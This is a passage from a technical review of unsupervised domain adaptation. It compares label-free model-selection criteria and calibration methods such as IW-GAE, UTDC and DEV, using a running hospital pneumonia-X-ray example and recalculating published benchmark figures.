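In the earlier example, image kind A had a weight of 0.5 and an error rate of 10 percent, and kind B had a weight of 3 and an error rate of 50 percent, which gave a true target error of 0.34. A sample of 200 source images should contain 160 of kind A and 40 of kind B, but by chance it might contain 150 and 50. With 15 errors on kind A and 25 on kind B, the weighted error is (15 × 0.5 + 25 × 3) / 200 = 0.4125. The average weight is 1.125 and the fraction in the formula is 0.58, so DEV gives 0.4125 − 0.58 × 0.125 = 0.34.

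With only two different weights, the correction removes this kind of noise completely. With many, it removes only part of it, and it does nothing about weights that are wrong in the first place. It can also go badly wrong itself. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that the score has no upper limit and can become huge when the weights hardly vary. (They print the formula without the minus sign, which would add noise instead of removing it.)

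### Criteria that use only target predictions

Other criteria use neither importance weights nor source labels. The simplest is entropy, which measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. A model that makes confident predictions has low entropy, even if it assigns every image to the same class.

InfoMax deals with that case by also requiring variety. If $p_i$ is the list of class probabilities for target image $i$, $\bar p$ is the average of these lists and $H$ is entropy, the score is

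$$\mathrm{IM}=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

A candidate scores well if each prediction is confident and the predictions as a whole cover many classes. The nuclear norm measures something similar. It is the sum of the singular values of a matrix containing the predicted probabilities, with one row for each image. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) scales it so that the highest possible value is 1.

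Both scores can mislead a hospital where pneumonia is rare. The table shows the scores a two-class model would get if it were completely certain of every prediction.

| Share of patients predicted to have pneumonia | InfoMax | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

If 10 percent of the patients have pneumonia, a perfect model belongs in the middle row. A model that predicts pneumonia for half of all patients would score higher than the perfect model on both measures.

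Several criteria use the structure of the target data. Soft neighbourhood density (SND) measures how similar each image's features are to those of the other images, and is high when every image has many close neighbours. It fails when a model maps all images to a single cluster. TransScore combines the quantity behind InfoMax with measures of how strongly the features cluster and how evenly the final layer separates the classes. MixVal blends pairs of target images, labels each blend using the model's predictions for the originals, and checks whether the model's prediction for the blend matches that label. In *SKADA-Bench*, Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues (2024) explain that blends within a cluster test its density, and blends across clusters test the boundary between classes.

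Another option is to compare the candidates with each other. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) describes a method that averages the predictions of all candidates and chooses the candidate that agrees most with the average. This is sensible if the candidates make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, the method will favour a candidate that makes it too.

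Circular validation uses both datasets. It adapts a model from source to target, predicts the target labels, uses those predictions to adapt a second model from target back to source, and checks the second model against the true source labels. Adapting two models doubles the training time.

All target-only scores become less informative if the model was trained to optimise them. A model trained to have low entropy will have low entropy whether or not it is accurate. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) lists entropy and InfoMax among the popular training objectives that can also serve as selection criteria. But *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods that adapt a model while it is in use, reports that choosing by a score from the training objective led to degenerate models. In that paper, source accuracy was the only label-free criterion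 that clearly separated workable models from degenerate ones. So a hospital could use source accuracy to discard failed candidates, even if it chooses among the rest another way.

### IW-GAE on OfficeHome

Joo and Klabjan compared these criteria on the twelve transfers between the four OfficeHome picture styles. All candidates came from one adaptation method, margin disparity discrepancy (MDD). In the first test, the candidates were the 30 checkpoints from a training run. In the second, they were models trained with eight values of one hyperparameter. The table gives the average target accuracy, in percent, of the chosen models over ten repetitions.

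| Criterion | Checkpoints | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (best candidate) | 68.95 | 68.01 |
| IW-GAE | 68.48 | 67.95 |
| TransScore | 68.38 | 67.87 |
| InfoMax | 68.38 | 67.79 |
| MixVal | 68.37 | 66.52 |
| IW-GAE with interval midpoints | 68.04 | 67.26 |
| Importance-weighted validation | 67.48 | 65.18 |
| Source validation | 67.47 | 65.45 |
| DEV | 67.39 | 66.00 |
| SND | 67.23 | 63.60 |
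| Worst candidate | 58.21 | 64.10 |

IW-GAE had the highest average in both tests. In the hyperparameter test, it matched the oracle on eleven of the twelve transfers, while InfoMax matched it on nine. Importance-weighted validation was no better than plain source validation. Joo and Klabjan suggest that inaccurate weights could be the reason.

However, the advantage over the best target-only score is only 0.10 points for checkpoints and 0.08 for hyperparameters. A typical OfficeHome style has about 4,000 images, so 0.1 points is about four more images classified correctly. The tables give no error bars, and a difference this small is weak evidence of which criterion would do better on other data.

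The target-only results also have problems. SND's average in the hyperparameter test is lower than the worst candidate's, which would be impossible if SND had been used to choose from the same candidates. On the transfer from art to clip art, the model chosen with SND had an accuracy of 44.55 percent, while the worst candidate had 52.51 percent. Apparently, at least some of the target-only scores were used to choose from a different set of models.

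Some of the averages do not match the individual results either. In the hyperparameter test, TransScore and InfoMax have identical results on all twelve transfers, but their printed averages are 67.87 and 67.79, of which only 67.79 is correct. When recalculated from the individual results, the checkpoint averages are 68.41 for InfoMax and 68.29 for TransScore. IW-GAE's lead over the best target-only score would then be 0.08 points for checkpoints and 0.16 for hyperparameters, which is still very small.

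### Where the 14 percent comes from

The paper's abstract reports a 14 percent improvement in model selection, which is the average of gains of 9 and 18 percent. These gains are measured as a share of the distance between the worst and the best candidate, not in points of accuracy.

For checkpoints, that distance is 10.74 points, and IW-GAE beat importance-weighted validation by 1.00 point, or 9 percent of it. For hyperparameters, the distance is only 3.91 points. IW-GAE's lead there was 0.69 points, or 18 percent of the distance, over the midpoint version, which Joo and Klabjan built themselves.

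The two percentages seem to be gains over different methods. The gains over the midpoint version would be 4 and 18 percent in the two tests, or 11 percent on average. The gains over the best older weighting method in each test would be 9 and 50 percent. Both comparisons are only with other weighting methods, and the gains over the best printed target-only average are 1 and 2 percent.

### Independent benchmarks

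Choosing without target labels is harder than many published results suggest, because researchers often use the target labels to choose the model whose accuracy they report. Lalou and colleagues warn that papers without a proper selection procedure overestimate performance. Selection with target labels continued in 2025. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects its models by nuclear norm, but notes that the methods it compares against all report the best accuracy found with target labels.

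The selection procedure can matter more than the training method. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz of models meant to work in new settings. When all methods used the same selection procedure, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as most of the specialised methods.

Musgrave and colleagues ran the largest early comparison, with one million checkpoints from ten adaptation methods and 31 transfers. No criterion was best throughout:

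- Source validation had the best average performance for six of the ten adaptation methods.
- A score that compares the predicted classes with clusters in the features was best for three others, including the most accurate.
- The nuclear norm was best on the datasets where source validation did poorly.
- SND was consistently the worst.

Even with the best criterion for each adaptation method, the chosen models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than the oracle's.

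Source validation also tended to rank the unadapted model first on DomainNet126, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art, although it ranked most checkpoints correctly. DANN, a widely used adaptation method, averaged 57.2 percent across the twelve transfers with the oracle's choices. Source validation picked the unadapted model every time, which gave 50.3 percent.

This example also shows why a criterion can have a high rank correlation with accuracy across thousands of models and still give the top score to a bad one. On one OfficeHome transfer, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. When Musgrave and colleagues gave more weight to the models at the top, the correlation fell to 0.25, because models with accuracies from 40 to 70 percent all had about the same entropy.

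Deng and colleagues compared twelve label-free scores on large sets of existing models, including 180 trained on ImageNet and 90 that combine vision and language. The table gives the average rank correlation with true accuracy for five of the scores. The WILDS column covers tissue slides, wildlife photographs and pictures in different styles, all from the WILDS collection of real-world shifts.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | WILDS | Average |
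|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ATC | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| DoC | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InfoMax | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Average confidence | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

ATC and DoC did very well on ImageNet and much worse on WILDS. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to thresholds and corrections that were fitted on source data and no longer suit the target. The nuclear norm did better on WILDS, including on a measure that gives extra weight to the best models, where it scored 0.75 and ATC scored 0.39.

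The tissue slides are closest to the hospital's problem, with two classes (tumour and no tumour) and 45 candidate models. ATC had a rank correlation of 0.11 there, InfoMax 0.62 and the nuclear norm 0.77. On the wildlife photographs, where some animals are much more common than others, InfoMax had a correlation of −0.19, so better models tended to get lower scores. Average confidence, one of the weakest scores overall, had a correlation of 0.91 on the same photographs.

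Deng and colleagues also varied the class balance while using the scores to compare one model's accuracy across datasets. The nuclear norm and InfoMax became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. A hospital with one pneumonia patient for every nine others has a ratio of 0.11, so it should be cautious with both scores.

The weighting methods had mixed results in *SIMSHIFT*, a benchmark that Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) built from engineering simulations. Its models predict quantities, such as the stress in a metal sheet, rather than classes. The researchers trained 1,508 models and looked for the best combination of adaptation method and selection criterion for each of 13 pairings of dataset and network type. The best combination used source validation in six cases, importance-weighted validation in four and DEV in three. They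 could identify these combinations only afterwards, using the target results.

A bad choice could be worse than no adaptation. On simulations of hot metal rolling, one type of network had a target error of 0.262 without adaptation. With one adaptation method, the model chosen by the oracle had an error of 0.209, the model chosen by importance-weighted validation had 0.294, and the model chosen by DEV had 1.934. The source and target simulations in this benchmark cover separate ranges of the main input, such as the thickness of the metal. No target input has a counterpart in the source data, so the theory behind importance weights does not apply to the raw inputs.

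None of these benchmarks included IW-GAE, so the evidence for its lead in model selection still comes from one adaptation method on OfficeHome.

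## Correcting the model's confidence

After choosing a model, the hospital still has to decide which predictions need a second look. It can use the estimates of group accuracy to correct the model's confidence in two ways. It can replace the confidence in each prediction with the estimated accuracy of the patient's group, as with the bedridden patients in the first section. Or it can rescale the confidence with a temperature, chosen so that the average confidence in each group comes as close as possible to the group's estimated accuracy.

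### Replacing or rescaling

Joo and Klabjan replace the model's confidence, which can raise it in one group and lower it in another. Scaling with a single temperature can't do this.

But with ten groups, the corrected confidence takes at most ten different values. If 400 X-rays share a confidence of 0.72 and the radiologist has time for only 100 of them, the corrected confidence doesn't help to choose which 100. It also covers only the predicted class, so a model for seven kinds of skin lesion would have no corrected probability for the other six. The reweighted estimates can also exceed 1, and Joo and Klabjan cap these at 1 in their plots.

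Rescaling keeps differences between individual predictions and gives every class a probability. However, one temperature usually can't match all the groups at once, and with two classes it can't bring the confidence below 0.50. (If a two-class model really is right less than half of the time in some group, the hospital should doubt the predictions themselves, because the other class is then more likely.)

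### What ECE leaves out

The squared error of a replaced confidence has two parts, which the first section described in words. As before, $\beta(x)$ is the chance that the prediction for input $x$ is right, $\alpha_T(G)$ is the true accuracy of group $G$ on the target data, and $\hat\alpha_T(G)$ is the estimate. With $P_T(G)$ for the group's share of the target data, Joo and Klabjan show that

$$\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[(\beta(X)-\hat\alpha_T(G_X))^2\bigr]=\sum_G P_T(G)\Bigl[\mathrm{Var}_T(\beta\mid G)+\bigl(\alpha_T(G)-\hat\alpha_T(G)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

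where $G_X$ is the group that input $X$ belongs to. The variance measures how much the predictions in a group differ in difficulty, and the last term is the squared error of the estimate.

Suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time for 40 percent of a group's patients and 50 percent of the time for the rest. The group's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, but the hospital estimates it at 0.70 and uses that as the confidence for every patient in the group. The confidence is then 20 points too low for the first set of patients and 20 points too high for the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04. Of this, 0.4 × 0.24² + 0.6 × 0.16² = 0.0384 comes from the spread in accuracy within the group, and 0.04² = 0.0016 comes from the error in the hospital's estimate.

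ECE is only 4 points here because it compares the average confidence of 0.70 with the average accuracy of 0.66. A perfect estimate would reduce ECE to zero, but the typical error for a patient would still be 19.6 points. A hospital could also get an ECE of zero by using the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every X-ray, but identical confidences would not help it decide which X-rays to send to the radiologist.

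The Brier score and the log loss do depend on the spread. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both.

| Confidence given to the group | ECE (points) | Brier score | Log loss |
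|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for everyone | 4 | 0.226 | 0.645 |
| 0.66 for everyone | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 |
| 0.90 for the easy cases, 0.50 for the hard ones | 0 | 0.186 | 0.546 |

By ECE the last two rows are equally good. The other two scores show that only the last row is a real improvement.

Joo and Klabjan report only ECE, but in a somewhat stricter form. They sort the target predictions into 15 bins by the model's original confidence instead of the corrected one. If they gave every prediction the same corrected confidence, the bins would show gaps between confidence and accuracy, because accuracy usually rises with the original confidence. But two populations with the same original confidence and different accuracy still share a bin, so this form of ECE doesn't detect the grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found after a shift.

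### Fitting a temperature with importance weights

A shift in the inputs doesn't always spoil calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, derived the exact condition under covariate shift. Let $q(X)$ be the list of class probabilities that the model gives to input $X$. The model is as well calibrated at $q$ on the target as on the source if and only if, for every class $k$,

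$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[P(Y=k\mid X)\mid q(X)=q\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_T\bigl[P(Y=k\mid X)\mid q(X)=q\bigr]$$

In words, the inputs that get the same probabilities must have the same average chance of belonging to each class in both settings.

In their example, each input is a number. Source inputs centre on −0.5 and target inputs on 0.5, so inputs near 1 are more common in the target data and inputs near −1 are rarer. At both 1 and −1, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, but the true probability is 0.50. The model is therefore overconfident by 25 percentage points at this confidence level before and after the shift. Likewise, a larger share of blurred images at the hospital does not harm calibration if blurred and sharp images with the same confidence are equally likely to be classified correctly.

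Without target labels, the hospital can't check this condition directly. Dong and colleagues estimate the chance of each class with an extra classifier, which they train on source labels using the main model's features. They then train the main model to reduce the difference between the two averages at each level of confidence. The extra classifier can be wrong about unfamiliar images too.

Older methods use importance weights to correct for the changed mix of images. They pick a single temperature on labelled source data that resemble the target data after weighting. As Joo and Klabjan describe them, the methods differ mainly in what they optimise:

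- **Weighted temperature scaling** (IW-TS) maximises the weighted log-likelihood, which is the same as minimising the weighted log loss.
- **CPCS**, from 2020, minimises the weighted Brier score.
- **TransCal**, also from 2020, minimises the weighted ECE, with extra steps to reduce the bias and variance of the weighted estimate.

In the earlier example with image kinds A and B, the model was right on 82 percent of the source predictions and 66 percent of the target predictions. If its confidence is 0.85 for every image, ordinary temperature scaling lowers this to 0.82. With the true weights, all three methods would lower it to 0.66. Wrong weights can lead to a much worse temperature, so the difficulty of estimating weights in high dimensions affects all three methods.

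### IW-GAE's calibration results

Joo and Klabjan tested IW-GAE against these methods on OfficeHome and two other image collections. DomainNet has images of 345 categories in several styles, and in VisDA, models learn from computer-generated images and then classify real ones. They trained the models with MDD and two other adaptation methods, CDAN and MCD. The table gives the average ECE on the target in percentage points. The best rival is the best method that Joo and Klabjan did not develop, and the oracle is a single temperature fitted with target labels.

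| Data and adaptation method | Uncorrected | Best rival | IW-GAE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, MDD | 27.37 | 19.79 (CPCS) | 8.93 | 8.42 |
| OfficeHome, CDAN | 22.44 | 11.30 (TransCal) | 11.13 | 7.44 |
| OfficeHome, MCD | 27.54 | 13.20 (TransCal) | 12.57 | 5.51 |
| DomainNet, CDAN | 10.06 | 9.22 (ordinary temperature scaling) | 6.32 | 3.02 |
| VisDA, CDAN | 21.63 | 18.79 (TransCal) | 14.70 | 5.48 |

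IW-GAE has the lowest average ECE in all five comparisons, and none of the other methods was reliable. TransCal came close to it on OfficeHome with CDAN and MCD, but made the ECE worse on all twelve DomainNet transfers, where it averaged 25.39. IW-GAE reduced the ECE on 45 of the 49 transfers.

The 22 percent improvement in the paper's abstract is the average of five relative gains of 53, 31, 21, 2 and 5 percent. The gain depends heavily on the adaptation method. On OfficeHome, IW-GAE more than halved the remaining error with MDD but was barely ahead of TransCal with CDAN and MCD.

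The gains also use different kinds of baseline. The 53 percent gain is over Joo and Klabjan's own midpoint version of IW-GAE, which scored 19.22. Over CPCS, it would be 55 percent. On DomainNet, the 31 percent gain is over ordinary temperature scaling, although the midpoint version did better, with 8.21. Over the midpoint version, the gain would be 23 percent. These choices of baseline don't change the overall average much.

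IW-GAE did worst on the transfer from art to product pictures with CDAN, where it raised the ECE from the uncorrected model's 18.38 to 29.82. With MDD, its ECE on the same transfer was 4.70, one of its best results. A user without labels would have had no obvious way to tell which case they were in. The other three failures were on DomainNet, and each raised the ECE by less than 3 points.

On six of the twelve OfficeHome transfers with MDD, IW-GAE had a lower ECE than the oracle, even though the oracle used the target labels. On the transfer from clip art to product pictures, for example, IW-GAE's ECE was 4.42 and the oracle's was 7.62. This can happen because the oracle uses only one temperature, while IW-GAE gives each of the ten groups its own confidence. The oracle's temperature is also the one with the best log-likelihood, and a different temperature may give a lower ECE.

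In experiments with two language models, XLM-R and GPT-2, none of the weighting methods, including IW-GAE, improved on the standard approach for data without a shift. Joo and Klabjan suspect that the shift was mild because these models had already been trained on similar text.

### Rescaling source accuracies

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy*, take the second route and fit a temperature to estimated accuracies. Their method, unsupervised target domain calibration or UTDC, doesn't use importance weights. It needs only an estimate of the model's overall accuracy on the target, for example from ATC:

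1. Sort the source predictions by confidence, cut them into bins of equal size, and measure the accuracy in each bin.
2. Multiply every bin accuracy by the estimated target accuracy divided by the source accuracy.
3. Sort the target predictions by confidence and cut them into the same number of bins.
4. Try a range of temperatures and keep the one that brings the average confidence in the target bins closest to the rescaled accuracies.

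The method pairs the most confident third of the target predictions with the most confident third of the source predictions, even if the confidence levels differ.

Suppose the source accuracies in three bins are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50, which gives 0.75 overall, and the estimated target accuracy is 0.60. The ratio of target to source accuracy is 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, so the estimates for the target bins are 0.76, 0.64 and 0.40. The table shows how UTDC would choose a temperature for a five-class model whose confidences in the three bins are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.62. For simplicity, the other four classes split the remaining probability equally.

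| Temperature | Top bin | Middle bin | Bottom bin | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 22.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 9.6 |
| Estimated accuracy | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.40 | |

UTDC would choose a temperature of 2 from these options. The middle bin would still be 6 points too low, because no single temperature fits all three bins.

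The multiplication assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. If accuracy fell only a little for confident predictions and a lot for uncertain ones, the true accuracies might be 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. The overall accuracy would still be 0.60, but UTDC's target for the top bin would be 0.76, which is 14 points too low. To support the assumption, Penso and Goldberger plot the accuracy in each bin for one OfficeHome transfer, from clip art to product pictures.

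They tested UTDC on nine OfficeHome transfers with three adaptation methods: DANN, its variant DANN+E, and CDAN+E, a variant of CDAN. The table gives the average adaptive ECE, which puts the same number of examples in each bin and was close to ordinary ECE in these tests.

| | CDAN+E | DANN+E | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 31.34 | 29.97 | 24.01 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 16.73 | 15.41 | 13.69 |
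| CPCS | 24.36 | 23.05 | 22.27 |
| TransCal | 22.09 | 25.25 | 29.64 |
| UTDC | 7.93 | 7.78 | 10.30 |
| UTDC with the true target accuracy | 7.24 | 5.95 | 5.53 |
| Oracle | 5.22 | 2.76 | 2.44 |

UTDC had by far the lowest average error of the label-free methods. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses no target data, came second and beat both weighting methods every time.

The methods' calibration errors differ because they choose different temperatures. With CDAN+E, the best temperature for the target was 2.86 on average. UTDC came closest with 2.50, followed by ordinary temperature scaling with 1.87, TransCal with 1.57 and CPCS with 1.46. On the transfer from art to clip art, CPCS chose 0.57. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the model, which was already overconfident, became more so, and its calibration error rose from 42.62 to 49.78.

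Ordinary temperature scaling beat UTDC on 4 of the 27 combinations of transfer and adaptation method. UTDC had an error of 18.62 on the transfer from product pictures to real-world photographs with DANN, compared with 15.88 without correction.

In Penso and Goldberger's results with CDAN+E, UTDC also improved on ordinary temperature scaling in Brier score (0.62 against 0.65) and log loss (1.95 against 2.18). The oracle's values were 0.61 and 1.92. So the improvement isn't limited to the kind of average that ECE measures.

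### Errors in the estimated accuracy

An error in the estimate of overall accuracy carries over to UTDC's bin estimates. If the overall estimate in the example were 0.65 instead of 0.60, the bin estimates would be 0.82, 0.69 and 0.43. These would be 6, 5 and 3 points too high, and the average error would be 5 points, the same as the error in the overall estimate.

In most of their tests, Penso and Goldberger estimated the overall accuracy with a method that Deng and Zheng published in 2021. It creates 50 altered copies of the source data, using changes such as cropping, flipping and blurring, and measures each copy's distance from the original and the model's accuracy on it. It then fits a straight line relating accuracy to distance, and uses this line to predict the accuracy on the target data from its distance to the source data. Penso and Goldberger compared this method with ATC and with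 projection norm, which retrains the model on its own predictions for the target data and uses the change in its parameters to predict the error.

| Accuracy estimate used in UTDC | OfficeHome: error of the estimate | OfficeHome: adaptive ECE | VisDA: error of the estimate | VisDA: adaptive ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 3.31 | 8.67 | 4.96 | 7.84 |
| ATC | 5.05 | 10.12 | 3.48 | 5.68 |
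| Projection norm | 6.26 | 11.55 | 6.30 | 10.20 |
| True accuracy | 0 | 6.24 | 0 | 2.27 |

On both collections, more accurate estimates gave better calibration. On OfficeHome, even the worst of the three estimates gave better calibration than the older methods. When Penso and Goldberger varied the ratio by hand on one transfer, UTDC also did much better than the older methods over a wide range of values.

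Running UTDC with the true accuracy shows how much of its remaining error comes from the accuracy estimate. On OfficeHome, the oracle averaged 3.47 over the three adaptation methods, and UTDC's average was 5.2 points higher. The accuracy estimate accounts for about 2.4 of those points. The other 2.8 remain even with the true accuracy, so they come mainly from using the same ratio for every bin. On VisDA, UTDC with the true accuracy scored 2.27, close to the oracle's 2.02, so almost the whole gap came from the accuracy estimate.

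### Does importance weighting miss the fall in accuracy?

Penso and Goldberger argue that importance weighting relies on a false assumption. For the transfer from art to clip art, they sorted the source images by their similarity to the target images and divided them into five equal parts. The model's accuracy was about the same in all five parts and well above its accuracy on the target.

If so, no weighting of the source images can reveal the drop. Suppose the model is right on 80 percent of the images in each of the five parts, but only 50 percent of the target images. Any weights that average 1 still give an estimated accuracy of 80 percent, so the temperature comes out too low, as it did for CPCS and TransCal in these tests.

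The same should apply to IW-GAE. If accuracy doesn't depend on the weights within a confidence group, and the weights have the right average, the estimate for the group equals its source accuracy. Yet IW-GAE reduced the ECE from 27.37 to 8.93 on OfficeHome with MDD.

One possible explanation is the tolerance in its optimisation, which allows the average weight in a group to be off by 0.3. If a group is equally common in both settings and has a source accuracy of 0.80 on every kind of image, a weight of 0.8 for all of them meets the averaging conditions and brings the objective to zero, provided that every bin's interval includes 0.8. The estimated target accuracy is then 0.64, so the method has in effect multiplied the source accuracy by a ratio, much as UTDC does. But a weight of 1.2 would also bring the objective to zero and give an estimate of 0.96, which is the non-identifiability issue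 described earlier. Joo and Klabjan did not test the method with zero tolerance, which would have shown whether its good results depend on the tolerance.

The case against the older methods is also weaker than the table for UTDC suggests. Penso and Goldberger write that earlier calibration methods for this setting "don't work at all". In Joo and Klabjan's experiments with CDAN, however, TransCal reduced the average ECE on the same nine OfficeHome transfers from 23.04 to 10.94. In Penso and Goldberger's experiments with CDAN+E, TransCal reduced it only from 31.34 to 22.09. Because the results differ so much between two closely related adaptation methods, it is risky to judge a calibration method by one set of models.

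For the same reason, nobody can tell from these results whether UTDC or IW-GAE is better. On the nine shared transfers, IW-GAE averaged 11.70 with CDAN and 9.09 with MDD, and UTDC averaged 7.93 with CDAN+E. But the uncorrected models had different errors to begin with, and neither paper tests the other's method. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025), a doctoral thesis released in 2026, presents the same UTDC results and again compares UTDC with only two other methods for shifted data, CPCS and TransCal, so it doesn't settle the question. Although the thesis is motivated mainly by medical imaging, it tests UTDC only on the general image collections.

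### More than one temperature, or no target data

A single temperature is especially limiting when a model labels every pixel of an image, because some parts of a scene change more than others. In *DA-Cal*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore train a small network to choose a temperature for each pixel. Without target labels, they train a temporary copy of the main model with the calibrated probabilities as labels, then adjust the temperatures so that the copy does better on true source labels and on the main model's own target predictions. They report better calibration on several benchmarks. But if the main model is confidently wrong about part of a target image, its predictions will push the temperatures in the wrong direction.

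Calibration without target labels is also an open problem in object detection, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move between settings. The survey finds no standard method that adapts a detector for both accuracy and calibration.

Sometimes a hospital needs a model with reliable confidence before it has collected any X-rays of its own. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this by changing how the model is trained. They remove fine detail from some training images, because shifts mostly affect fine detail and models tend to rely on it too much. This alone would make the model underconfident on source data, so they also remove the part of each training update that would worsen calibration there. They report that calibration error fell by 40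 percent on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals.

Using target data can still make a large difference. Joo and Klabjan tested two older methods that don't use it, PTS and AvUTS, on OfficeHome with MDD. PTS had an average ECE of 21.91 and AvUTS had 28.17, compared with 27.37 for the uncorrected model and 8.93 for IW-GAE, which does use target data.

### Measuring calibration under label shift

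The methods so far mostly assume covariate shift. The hospital can also estimate calibration error under label shift, where pneumonia becomes more common and nothing else changes. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) uses one weight per class, $w_k$, which is class $k$'s share of the target data divided by its share of the source data. These weights are much easier to estimate than weights for whole images.

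The hospital first has to find out how common pneumonia has become. Suppose the model detects 80 percent of pneumonia cases in the source data and wrongly reports pneumonia for 5 percent of the other patients. Under label shift, these rates stay the same. If the model now predicts pneumonia for 27.5 percent of patients, the true share $\pi$ must satisfy $0.80\pi+0.05(1-\pi)=0.275$, so $\pi=0.30$. If the share was 10 percent in the source data, pneumonia has a weight of $0.30/0.10=3$.

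Next, the hospital sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of pneumonia. Let $n_k(B)$ be the number of source images of class $k$ in bin $B$, out of $n$ source images, and let $m(B)$ be the number of target images in the bin, out of $m$. The estimated share of class $k$ among the target images in the bin is

$$\hat P_T(Y=k\mid B)=\frac{\hat w_k\,n_k(B)/n}{m(B)/m}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 source images have a predicted probability around 0.40, and 20 of those 50 show pneumonia, so the model is calibrated in this bin on the source data. If pneumonia is three times as common in the target data, and 83 of 1,000 target images fall in the same bin, the estimated share of pneumonia in the bin is 3 × 0.020/0.083 = 0.72. The model's 0.40 is 32 percentage points too low. Repeating this for all the bins and averaging the gaps gives the calibration error.

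Popordanoska and colleagues compared their estimates with the true values for eight models, four that rate product reviews and four that recognise animals in wildlife photographs. The table shows two of each kind. Its figures come from squared gaps averaged over the classes, so they aren't comparable with the ECE values above.

| Task and model | Error on source | True error on target | Estimated error on target |
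|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Wildlife, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Wildlife, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

Across all eight models, the estimates ranged from 15 percent too low to 28 percent too high, and every one was closer to the truth than the source value. But the researchers created these shifts by resampling the classes, so the label shift assumption held by design. At a real hospital, the patients and the scanner would probably differ too.

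The class weights can also directly update a classifier's output, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. The hospital multiplies each class's probability by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a pneumonia probability of 0.40, with weights of 3 for pneumonia and 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 for no pneumonia, this gives 1.20/(1.20 + 0.47) = 0.72, the same as the estimate for the bin. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the prediction, here from no pneumonia to pneumonia. The corrected probability is right only if the model was calibrated on the source data.

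Estimates are again least reliable for rare classes. Popordanoska and colleagues found the class weights unreliable when the source data contained fewer than 20 examples of a class. In a test with tissue slides, their estimates of the calibration error also became less accurate as tumours became rarer in the source data. In the most extreme case, the model was trained on 16,000 images without a tumour and 160 with one.

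## When label-free estimates fail

Every method described so far makes an assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, and an invented example shows why. A model predicts pneumonia when an X-ray is cloudy and no pneumonia when it is clear. The source data are 1,000 labelled X-rays.

| | Cloudy | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 10 |
| No pneumonia | 90 | 810 |

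The model is right on 900 of them, so its source accuracy is 0.90. At the new hospital, 500 of 1,000 unlabelled X-rays are cloudy. At least two explanations fit:

- **Label shift:** pneumonia has become more common. It still makes 90 percent of patients' images cloudy, and 10 percent of other patients' images are cloudy too. This gives 500 cloudy images if 500 patients have pneumonia. The model is right on 450 of these patients and 450 of the others, so its accuracy is still 0.90.
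- **Covariate shift:** the patients are older and have cloudier lungs for all sorts of reasons, but a cloudy image still means pneumonia half of the time. The model is then right on 250 of the cloudy images and about 494 of the clear ones, so its accuracy is 0.74.

The labelled source data and the unlabelled target images are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both. That estimate will be wrong by almost 8 points or more in one of them.

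The general proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the hospital knows the source data and the target inputs perfectly, but two different relations between target inputs and labels are still possible.
2. Find the inputs for which the chance of pneumonia differs between the two.
3. Take a classifier that predicts "no pneumonia" where the first relation gives the higher chance, and "pneumonia" where it gives the lower one.
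4. This classifier is wrong more often under the first relation than under the second, although all the available data are the same.

The hospital can therefore work out the accuracy of every possible classifier only if the assumptions leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels. It could then also work out the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as learning the task.

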